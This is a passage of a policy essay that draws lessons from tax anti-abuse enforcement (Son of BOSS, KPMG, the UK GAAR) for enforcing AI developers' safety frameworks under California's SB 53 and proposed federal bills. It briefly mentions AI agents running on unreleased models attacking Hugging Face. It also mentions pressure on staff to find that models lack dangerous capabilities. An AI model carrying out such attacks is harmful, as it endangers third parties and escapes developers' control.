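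The IRS has also lost penalties because its own staff complied with a rule only on paper. A supervisor generally has to approve a penalty in writing, which is meant to stop agents from threatening penalties just to force a settlement. TXCPA's *TIGTA Report Reveals $68 Million in Backdated IRS Penalty Approvals* (2026) reports that the IRS reviewed 1,268 cases about tax deductions for giving up the right to develop land and found backdated approvals in seven. The IRS conceded $68 million in penalties. Seven cases are a small share, but the IRS penalises others for the same kind of falsely dated paperwork.

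### Son of BOSS and KPMG

The IRS did much better against a shelter called Son of BOSS, which promoters sold to wealthy people in the late 1990s and 2000. The shelter worked by counting an asset and ignoring the obligation that came with it. An investor might buy an option for $10 million, sell a nearly matching one for $9.9 million, and put both into a partnership. Together they were worth about $100,000, but he counted only the $10 million as the cost of his share. When he disposed of the share, he reported a loss of about $9.9 million that he had never suffered.

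The IRS got investors' names from promoters' lists, some of which it obtained through court-enforced summonses. The IRS's *Strong Response to "Son of Boss" Settlement Initiative* reported at least 500 previously undisclosed transactions in one year. Under the settlement the agency offered in 2004, investors had to give up the whole claimed loss and, unless they had already disclosed the transaction, pay a penalty of 10% or 20%. Those who refused faced a 40% penalty under the rules of the time. The commissioner said the agency knew the identities of investors who had not come forward (IRS, 2005).

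By July 2005, more than 1,200 taxpayers had paid over $3.7 billion under the Son of BOSS offer, according to the IRS's *Robust Response for Executive Stock Option Initiative* (2005). About 750 others had refused the offer or did not qualify. A parallel offer to executives who had deferred tax on stock options brought in seven executives and four companies that the IRS had not known about. But the agency's usual three-year limit for assessing tax was too short for it to deal with every Son of BOSS investor it identified.

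The government also pursued those who sold such schemes. In August 2005 the accounting firm KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing and agreed to pay $456 million, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005). Prosecutors said its shelters had produced at least $11 billion in false losses, which were used to evade at least $2.5 billion in tax. The payment was less than a fifth of that tax, but up to about four times KPMG's fees from the shelters, which the Department of Justice put at $115 million or more.

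Prosecutors charged KPMG with conspiracy but agreed to defer the case. They dropped it in January 2007 because the firm had kept its side of the agreement, which included making a payment and accepting an outside monitor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*. Eighteen individuals still faced charges. A judge later dismissed the cases against thirteen of them because the government had pressured KPMG to stop paying their legal fees, so most of the people accused of running the scheme never faced a jury. A jury convicted three others.

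### Who wins these cases

The most systematic evidence comes from Blank and Staudt's *Corporate Shams* (2012). They read 919 federal tax cases that the Supreme Court decided from 1909 onwards and found 364 about corporate tax. From the government's briefs, they identified 137 cases in which it had accused a company of abuse, whether or not the Court mentioned the accusation. The government won 61% of these.

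After the Second World War, the government was 18 percentage points less likely to win when it alleged corporate abuse than in other tax cases, controlling for factors such as the economy and which party had appealed. Over the whole century, the gap was 7 points, which could be due to chance.

Blank and Staudt also tested which facts helped the government. A claim for a tax refund raised its chance of winning by 28 points. The lack of a business purpose, which lawyers and scholars discuss at length, raised it by only 7 points, which again could be due to chance. A third party's involvement lowered it by 21 points, although government lawyers treat this as a sign of abuse. They suggest that the justices may see an outsider's involvement as evidence of a genuine bargain, much as the Court did with the independent lender in *Frank Lyon*. An AI developer that hires an outside evaluator may get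 the same benefit of the doubt. Whoever judges the developer should check that the evaluator is more independent than Enron's outside investors were.

The results may differ in lower courts. TaxProf Blog's *Use of Judicial Doctrines in Federal Tax Cases Decided by Trial Courts* summarises Daniel Schneider's study of decisions from 1993 to 2006. He found that government victories were associated with the business purpose doctrine, and that taxpayers invoked substance doctrines half as often as the government did, sometimes to their advantage.

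A win rate of 61% shows that substance arguments can win difficult cases, but it doesn't measure the share of abusive schemes that the tests catch. The IRS never finds some schemes and settles many others. The Supreme Court then chooses a few disputes, often because lower courts disagree.

### Checking whether a remedy worked

When a merger would harm competition, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) often lets it proceed if the companies sell part of their business (a divestiture) to a buyer that can replace the lost competitor. The companies can keep their promise by completing the sale, even if the buyer then fails. In 2017 the FTC published a study of whether these remedies had worked, covering all 89 merger orders it had issued from 2006 to 2012.

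The FTC (2017) used three methods to judge 89 orders. For 50 orders, its staff interviewed people in the market and required significant competitors to hand over seven years of sales data. For 15 orders on supermarkets, funeral homes, dialysis clinics and similar businesses, they sent questionnaires to the buyers. They judged the other 24, all on pharmaceuticals, from internal and public information.

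In the 50 detailed case studies, the staff asked whether competition had survived or recovered. Every divestiture of an ongoing business succeeded. Remedies for mergers between companies at different stages of production, such as a manufacturer and its supplier, also achieved their goals. Sales of selected assets, such as a product line without the rest of the business, succeeded about 70% of the time.

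The FTC concluded that its remedies were generally effective. Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Issues Report Confirming the Effectiveness of Its Own Merger Remedies* (2017) pointed out that close to 20% of the orders in the case studies had failed. The FTC was evaluating its own remedies, and a buyer's answers to a questionnaire are weaker evidence than a competitor's sales data. The comparison between types of remedy is also uncertain, because whole businesses may have been easier to sell in markets where competition was already healthier. Even so, the FTC looked for failures and published the ones it found.

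One of the best-known failures happened too late to be included in the study. In 2015 the supermarket chains Albertsons and Safeway merged after agreeing to sell 168 stores. Haggen, a chain with 18 stores in the Pacific Northwest, bought 146 of them. It filed for bankruptcy that September, less than eight months after the FTC announced the agreement. Haggen accused Albertsons of sabotaging the transfer, which Albertsons denied, and the two companies settled. Albertsons later bought back some of the stores. Albertsons had sold the stores as promised, but in many towns the new competitor was gone within a year.

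An AI regulator could make the same mistake by ordering a developer to hire outside testers and then checking only that it signed a contract. The testers might have too few staff, or see the model too late. In a study like the FTC's, the regulator would check two years later how many dangerous faults the testers had found and whether the developer had fixed them before release. The power to demand data from other companies would also matter, since customers and cloud providers may have records of incidents that the developer missed.

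### When authorities accept the form

Judges and prosecutors can mistake having a compliance programme for obeying the law. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), the sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether the judge mentioned structures such as an anti-discrimination policy or a grievance procedure, whether the judge treated them as relevant, and whether the judge deferred to them. A judge deferred by accepting a structure's existence as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether it worked.

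All three became more common over time. Judges were most likely to defer when the employee had little power and when the case depended on something the judges could not directly observe. Disputes about AI safety often depend on such things, because a judge can read a developer's monitoring policy much more easily than she can tell whether the monitoring would catch a dangerous model.

Edelman's evidence is limited because most discrimination disputes end without a written opinion, and a judge who deferred to a grievance procedure may still have reached the right result. The study does show that judges increasingly drew the inference without the evidence needed to support it.

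In fields from environmental law to securities law, American companies can reduce their liability by having an "effective" compliance programme. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec found little evidence that such programmes reduced misconduct, and argued that many were largely window dressing. She also described companies' incentive to adopt cosmetic programmes, which earn the same legal credit for less money if an authority cannot tell them from real ones. Some programmes may still work in ways that the studies of the time could not detect.

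In US criminal sentencing, a convicted organisation can get a lower fine if it had an effective compliance programme at the time of the offence. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2022 that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 had received this reduction. Nearly 90% had no compliance programme.

The count includes only organisations that prosecutors charged and courts convicted, so it does not show that judges see through cosmetic programmes or that real ones hardly exist. Organisations with good programmes may be missing from it, because a good programme may prevent the crime or, if it does not, lead prosecutors not to bring charges.

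Suppose 500 of 1,000 companies have good compliance programmes. Ten of those 500 commit a crime, and prosecutors charge only one because they give the other nine credit for their programmes. Among the 500 without good programmes, 50 commit a crime and prosecutors charge 40. If all 41 charged companies are convicted, only one of them (about 2%) has a good programme, even though half of all companies have one and the programmes cut crime by 80%.

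The same figure could also be consistent with much misplaced trust. If nine cosmetic programmes had fooled prosecutors into dropping cases, those companies would also be missing from the count. KPMG admitted to a crime but is missing because its prosecution was deferred and no court sentenced it. Finding out whether prosecutors credit programmes that work would require examining the cases they declined or deferred and the evidence they relied on.

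### The deterrence arithmetic

Whether an undisclosed tax scheme pays off depends heavily on the chance of detection. Suppose the scheme saves 100. If the IRS detects it and wins, the taxpayer repays the 100 and owes a penalty of 40. If the chance of that is *p*, the expected gain is 100 − 140*p*, which is zero when *p* is 100/140, or about 71%. At the 20% penalty rate, the break-even chance is 100/120, or about 83%. Below those levels the scheme pays off on average, leaving aside interest, fees and damage to the taxpayer's reputation.

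The government has to win cases as well as detect schemes. If the IRS found every scheme but won only 61% of the time, as it did in the Supreme Court abuse cases, an undisclosed scheme would still gain an average of 100 − 140 × 0.61, or about 15. Its win rate in ordinary cases is probably higher, since the Supreme Court hears unusually close ones.

The lower penalty rate for disclosure may not persuade many people to disclose either. If the IRS defeats 60% of the schemes that taxpayers disclose, disclosing one costs an average of 72 (120 × 0.6). Hiding it is cheaper unless the chance that the IRS finds and defeats it exceeds 51%. This is why the IRS needs client lists and separate penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions.

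The Son of BOSS settlement worked in different conditions because the IRS already had investors' names. For every $100 of tax owed, an investor who accepted a 20% penalty paid $120, while one who refused risked paying $140 after losing in court. Refusing was cheaper on average unless the chance of losing was above 86%, or 79% for someone offered the 10% rate. About two-thirds of the known investors accepted, which suggests that many expected to lose or wanted to avoid the cost and worry of a trial.

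SB 53 has a weaker penalty than any of these. Forlini reports that the maximum is $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The Midas Project alleges three violations by OpenAI, which would cost the company at most $3 million. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's revenue had reached $10 billion a quarter, which is about $3 million every 40 minutes.

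A more basic problem than the size of the cap is that SB 53 lets a developer keep whatever it gained from a breach, while a taxpayer who loses must return the gain and also pay a penalty. Suppose a promised safeguard would delay a release by a month and cost the company $50 million in sales. The penalty for skipping it would be at most $1 million, so the breach would be profitable even if the state caught the company every time. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to make the breach unprofitable.

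The size of a penalty depends heavily on what counts as one violation. In its suit over the Hugging Face attack, California seeks $2,500 per violation under its Unfair Competition Law. In an earlier case about the marketing of pelvic implants, California courts counted each of Johnson & Johnson's misleading communications as a separate violation, at $1,250 each, and the final penalty was $302 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the maximum for a year without a required safeguard could be $365 million if a court counted each day as a violation, or $1 million if it counted one violation per model.

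The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover, so the maximum grows with the company. For one with $40 billion in annual revenue, it is $1.2 billion, which is about eleven days' revenue and 400 times the $3 million in the California example. But regulators often impose much less than the maximum. In 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion, about 1% of its revenue, under a law that allowed 4%. Turnover is also a poor measure of the gain from a breach, so the same percentage could be too harsh for a minor lapse and too lenient for a very profitable one.

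An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, can cost a company more than a fine. If a new model would add 5% to revenue of $10 billion a quarter, each week's delay would cost about $38 million. A judge could block the release until the promised safeguard worked, which would remove the gain a company keeps after paying SB 53's penalty. A company that disobeyed would be in contempt of court, and the judge could raise the fines until it complied.

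Orders can also make a second breach much more expensive than the first. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. It paid no fine but accepted an order governing its later conduct. In 2019, after the FTC accused it of violating that order, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue.

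## Fixed rules or judgement after the fact

Lawmakers who want developers to serve the purpose of a commitment, as well as its words, can settle what that purpose requires either before anyone acts or afterwards. They can write a rule in advance, such as "outside testers must have the model for 30 days". Or they can write a standard, such as "outside testers must have enough time", and let a court decide later whether 12 days was enough. Most laws mix the two. In SB 53, the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident is a rule, while the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith is a standard.

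### What rules and standards cost

The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow treated the choice largely as a question of cost in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Rules cost more to write than standards because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance, including for cases that may never happen. Using a standard costs more, since each company has to predict what a court will think, or pay a lawyer to do so, and the court still has to work out the answer. Rules therefore suit conduct that happens often and in much the same way, while standards suit conduct that is rare or varied.

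Suppose a regulator would have to spend $3 million to find out how long outside testers need with a new model before it could write a rule. Under a standard, the developer and the court would together spend $100,000 on that question in each case. The rule pays for itself after 30 cases. But if models change so fast that the regulator has to repeat the research every year, the rule needs 30 cases a year to break even, and only a handful of companies train frontier models. A rule is the less expensive choice for encrypting model weights or reporting incidents, since every developer has to do these things repeatedly and in similar ways.

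Kaplow also pointed out that people are more likely to learn what the law requires, and to follow it, when the requirements are set before they act. This matters for safety because a court's explanation of how much testing was enough comes too late to change how the model in the case was tested.

These costs change when people search for gaps in the rules. David Weisbach, a law professor who had worked on tax policy at the US Treasury, explained why in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). Any simple rule gets some unusual transactions wrong. In most fields this hardly matters, because those transactions stay rare. In tax, people can choose the transactions that the rule gets wrong, and once an adviser finds one, hundreds of clients may buy it. The legislature then adds an exception, which has gaps of its own, and the law gets longer without getting much harder to avoid. Weisbach argued that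 a general standard against abuse would let the ordinary rules stay simple.

An AI law could develop the same way. A rule might require new safety tests after any update that raises a model's score on a certain benchmark by more than ten points. A developer could avoid the tests by releasing two six-point updates a month apart. If lawmakers responded by adding up all the updates in a year, the developer could put the next improvement into a separate "mode" that the rule doesn't count. A standard that required new tests whenever a model let users do dangerous things that the tested version didn't would cover all of these cases, but somebody would have to judge each one.

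### The pressure on a fixed trigger

Anthropic's old voluntary policy was an experiment with a fixed rule. The company could deploy a model only if it was far enough below the next capability threshold or if the stronger safeguards were already in place. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, published an account of how the old rule had worked on the day version 3.0 of the policy came out in February 2026.

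Karnofsky thought Anthropic's policy had worked well when the target was difficult but within reach. For example, the policy called for safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that could withstand jailbreaks. Meeting that requirement took help from people across the company who had other priorities, including those who ran the production systems and those who dealt with customers whose harmless requests the safeguards had blocked. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something like the policy.

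Staff generally understood the next thresholds to require security against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that security in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have done the company extreme damage, and he thought it would have done the public little good. He described feeling pressure, as a result, to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities and that safeguards were on track.

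The evidence was uncertain enough for such pressure to matter. Anthropic switched on its stronger safeguards in May 2025. More than nine months later, and despite a large randomised trial, it still could not show whether the risk was low or high, so an honest evaluator could defend either answer. Karnofsky also warned that when staff consider a requirement unreasonable, they may work hard to meet its letter rather than its spirit. A fixed rule can have this effect even on people who care about safety.

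He preferred public goals that staff believe they can meet. A company that misses one faces embarrassment and awkward performance reviews but doesn't have to stop training models.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answered that public anger over broken promises was what had enforced the old commitments. He thought a list of aspirations would give the company much less reason to prepare than the prospect of having to stop. He also quoted Chris Painter of METR, who feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

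Other critics objected mainly to how Anthropic had presented the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. But he called the policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to drop it, provided people held the company to account for the broken promise. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted much of this. He wrote that he and some colleagues had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and that this deserved criticism.

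Karnofsky's account is better evidence against letting a company measure itself than against fixed triggers in general. If an outside laboratory decided whether a model had crossed the threshold, the pressure on Anthropic's staff would matter less. If a law applied the same threshold to every American developer, a company that stopped would not lose its lead to a domestic rival. But the outside laboratory may not know whether the model is dangerous either, so the law has to specify who bears the burden of proof.

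### The United Kingdom's anti-abuse rule

UK tax law has combined detailed rules with a general standard since 2013. The General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) leaves the tax code in place but lets the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), cancel the tax benefit of an abusive arrangement. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) describes how the rule works.

An arrangement is abusive if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in all the circumstances. Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. The judge decides whether a reasonable person could think the arrangement reasonable, even if the judge disagrees, so the taxpayer wins if sensible people could differ. The judge considers whether the results fit the principles behind the law, whether the arrangement exploits a shortcoming in the law, and whether any steps were contrived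 or abnormal. Mrs Gregory's six-day company would very probably fail. Someone who moves savings into a tax-free account would pass, because Parliament created the account for that purpose.

HMRC must refer arrangements to an independent panel before it finally applies the rule, though it can issue provisional notices without doing so, according to its *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel* (2018). The chair picks three members, who normally give their opinion within 60 days, according to ICAS's *Dirty dozen*. They can find the arrangement reasonable or unreasonable, or say that they don't have enough information. A court must take their opinion into account but can disagree with it, and HMRC has to prove the abuse. If HMRC succeeds, it adjusts the tax and can add a penalty of up to 60%.

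By June 2022 HMRC had published 19 of the GAAR Advisory Panel's opinions, at least 80% of them about contrived ways of paying employees and directors. HMRC had used the panel's opinions in more than 3,700 notices, because promoters sell the same scheme to many people. A minister told Parliament in April 2019 that every opinion so far had favoured HMRC, but in a later case about repaying a loan through transactions between group companies, the GAAR Advisory Panel (2022) found that the taxpayer had acted reasonably. The GAAR Advisory Panel (2026) rejected a scheme to avoid inheritance tax by giving shares to an employee trust, and in July the panel (2026) rejected another arrangement for disguising pay. The public record is incomplete because HMRC publishes an opinion only if it can hide the taxpayer's identity (HMRC, *Tax avoidance*, 2017).

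Tax Research UK's *The new General Anti-Abuse Rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) complained that the panel's members came from private tax firms and the tax departments of big business, and would probably tolerate more avoidance than the public would. HMRC chooses which cases to refer, so the early run of opinions in its favour may not answer this complaint. If HMRC expected a lenient panel, it would send only blatant schemes and win nearly all of them. The long series of similar pay schemes fits that explanation, but a simpler one is that promoters sold a lot of them.

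An AI panel would have a similar problem with its membership, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. Each of its opinions would also cover fewer cases. HMRC can apply one opinion to hundreds of buyers of the same tax scheme, but AI developers' arrangements are likely to differ from one another.

### A clause for safety frameworks

A comparable clause in a law like SB 53 might read:

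> 1. A developer may not rely on an arrangement that removes or weakens a safeguard, test or report in its framework if nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action. The developer must instead do what the framework would have required without the arrangement.
> 2. An arrangement includes an amendment to the framework, a new definition of a term in it, and a series of connected steps.
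> 3. The court must consider the purpose of this Act, what the framework led the public to expect, the timing, any contrived step, and whether another measure protects the public equally well.
> 4. A developer acts reasonably when it makes a specific choice that this Act offers. The general right to amend a framework is not such a choice.
> 5. Before seeking a penalty, the Attorney General must obtain the opinion of three experts who have no financial interest in any developer. The court must consider the opinion but need not follow it.
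> 6. A court may suspend a release until the experts report, unless the developer shows that its arrangement is reasonable.

The UK rule applies only if a tax advantage was a main purpose of the arrangement. The clause deliberately omits that condition, so whether it applies depends on the arrangement's effect, whatever the developer's motive.

Suppose a developer promises outside testers 30 days with every model before deployment, and its framework defines deployment as giving access to anyone outside the company other than testers. A rival is about to release a strong model, and the testers need until the middle of June. On May 24 the developer redefines deployment as release to the general public. On May 31 it gives the model to 400 business customers, which together have two million employees. On June 20 it publishes the new definition, explaining that business customers sign contracts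 and are easy to trace.

The developer has kept to the words of its framework and published the change within SB 53's 30 days, although the public learned of it almost three weeks after the release. Under the draft clause, the panel would start from the purpose of the promise, which was to find dangerous faults before outsiders could run into or exploit them. Two million people now have the model. The contracts may discourage misuse, but they don't find faults, and nothing else has replaced the tests. The change came a week before the release it permitted. The developer would almost certainly lose and have to withdraw the model until the testers had finished.

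The answer changes with the facts. Suppose the developer had given the model only to the security teams of five banks, logged every request and delayed the general release until the testers had finished. Some experts would still have preferred to wait, but a sensible person could approve of the plan, so the developer would win. If the developer had changed the definition six months earlier, the timing would matter much less, and the panel would focus on what had replaced the tests.

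The double test gives the developer the benefit of the doubt, which is right when the state wants to punish it. That is harder to justify when a court is deciding whether a possibly dangerous model should stay available. Paragraph 6 therefore uses a single test and requires the developer to prove its case. The court would also need to act quickly, since an opinion that took 60 days would have arrived long after May 31.

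A simple rule would handle the original case more easily. If amendments that weaken a safeguard had to be published at least 30 days before taking effect, the developer would have had to announce its new definition by May 1. The general clause would still be needed for a developer that plans further ahead.

### Notice, lawyers, promises and expertise

Developers could object that a clause like this doesn't tell them in advance what the law forbids, and tax law offers some support for that objection. Choi, in *The substantive canons of tax law*, argues that courts have traditionally framed anti-abuse doctrines as lists of factors that ignore the statute at issue. Some judges consider the statute anyway, and the results are inconsistent. He would treat the doctrines as presumptions that the statute's text or purpose can rebut. Paragraphs 3 and 4 of the draft take a similar approach by tying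 the test to the act's purpose and protecting the choices the act offers.

The British also publish guidance on their rule. HMRC's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020), which has the panel's approval, gives many examples of ordinary planning that the rule does not touch. A regulator could go further and offer advance rulings, as the IRS does for many transactions. The taxpayer describes a plan, and the IRS states in writing how it will treat the plan. The ruling generally protects the taxpayer only if the description was accurate and complete. A developer that wanted to redefine deployment could ask first and expect an answer within, say, ten working days. If it chose not to ask, it would have little basis for complaining later that it had not been warned.

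Another objection is that vague standards favour whoever can afford the best lawyers. This worries small firms in most fields, but SB 53's main duties fall only on large developers. The more realistic danger is that rich developers will outspend the state. A panel helps because its opinion costs much less than a trial. Detailed rules don't protect against expensive lawyers either, as Project Soy showed.

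The objection that companies will promise less if courts read their promises strictly is harder to answer. Karnofsky observed that lawmakers find it much easier to require things that developers already do, so a company that stops making ambitious promises also deprives lawmakers of examples to copy. The best protection is to require by law that every framework contain a measurable threshold for each major risk, a named person who can stop a release, and an outside test before deployment. A developer could then avoid strict enforcement only of promises that go beyond these requirements. Courts could judge those promises more gently, for example by ordering the company to explain a breach before considering a penalty.

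Lawmakers could also reward good promises with a safe harbour, a set of steps that guarantees compliance. A developer might satisfy its testing duty by giving independent testers the final version for 30 days and publishing their findings. This gives the company certainty, but a safe harbour is a fixed rule and so has the problem Weisbach describes. A developer could allow the full 30 days but choose testers who know nothing about biology. The company should therefore lose the protection if it knew of a serious danger that the tests did not cover.

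Finally, regulators may not understand the technology well enough to judge it. That is a serious objection to officials setting technical thresholds on their own, but many questions of substance are less technical. A regulator can see that a company changed a definition a week before it mattered without knowing how to train a model. The state can hire or borrow specialists for harder cases. The UK AI Security Institute's successful attack on GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that a government can build this expertise, though it will have to pay salaries that compete with the industry's.

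### When nobody can undo the harm

If HMRC wins a case five years late, it can still collect the tax, with interest. Almost everything in the tax doctrines depends on this. Courts could take their time deciding what Mrs Gregory's company really was, because the delay did no irreparable harm. AI developers' commitments concern harms that no court can undo, such as deaths in an attack or the spread of stolen model weights.

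Financial penalties are also a weak deterrent against a very large harm, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, which is an average cost of $10 billion. If the company is worth $500 billion, its own average loss is at most $500 million, even if a court is certain to hold it liable for everything. If the release would earn it $2 billion, the company can expect to profit while the public bears a far larger risk. A bigger fine wouldn't help, since the company could not pay it.

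The main argument for requiring approval before release is that, when a model's safety is in doubt, the developer must wait until a regulator is satisfied. If the law only imposes penalties afterwards, the people the model might harm bear the risk instead. But a slow regulator would delay useful models along with dangerous ones, and one without good tests might approve a dangerous model and give everyone false confidence in it.

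Approval before release also does not cover models that a company never releases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on unreleased models, so a release licence would not have stopped them. A law meant to prevent such incidents has to cover training and internal use.

### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in December 2026, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. This is a change from the original FRONTIER Act of July, which aimed for uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state regulation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

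The FRONTIER Act, as Representative Lori Trahan has revised it, is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could block a dangerous model only after recognising the danger. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If officials are slow or unsure, a model reaches the public under a power to block but remains unreleased under a licensing system.

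The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes further. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside the companies, let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The evaluators might have seen the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, and the liability provision appears to cover it. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, during which developers could release several new models.

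Each of these designs still needs a test of substance. A licensing law has to define "advanced model" and "release", so a company could still describe a new model as a mode of an old one, as Google did in effect with Deep Think. A power to block raises the same problem, since officials can't block a model they don't know exists. A clause like the one above would let a regulator under any of the three bills disregard such a label.

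### The case for leaving standards to developers

One argument against government standards is that a fixed requirement can easily go wrong. Karnofsky's best example is his worry that Anthropic's policy had led it to concentrate on stopping thieves from copying model weights and to neglect less glamorous security work that would have protected the company against many kinds of attack. A government that wrote the same priority into law would impose the mistake on every developer, and would probably take longer to correct it. Karnofsky also argued that burdensome requirements with modest benefits can turn people against safety rules. He would rather let outsiders compare what companies publish about their risks, so that a good report from one puts pressure on the rest.

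That pressure depends on customers, employees and journalists caring enough to compare the reports. xAI's record with its honesty limit suggests that the pressure is weakest when a company has the most to gain from releasing a model. In a letter to Senate leaders that September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding standards, and that independent audits should be compulsory. They said neither lawmakers nor the public had meaningful insight into whether companies were keeping their commitments.

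Developers also try to shape the laws that would bind them. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than under existing law. Although this is a critic's reading of a discussion draft, it gives lawmakers a reason to get technical advice from people who don't work for the companies.

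Lawmakers can let developers choose their methods without letting them decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer knows better than an official how to make its model resist jailbreaks, but that knowledge gives it no special authority to decide what danger other people should accept. Karnofsky himself did not want to leave everything to developers. He expected some regulators to read Anthropic's new policy as an admission that the company could not keep risks low without regulation, and he wrote that they would be right.
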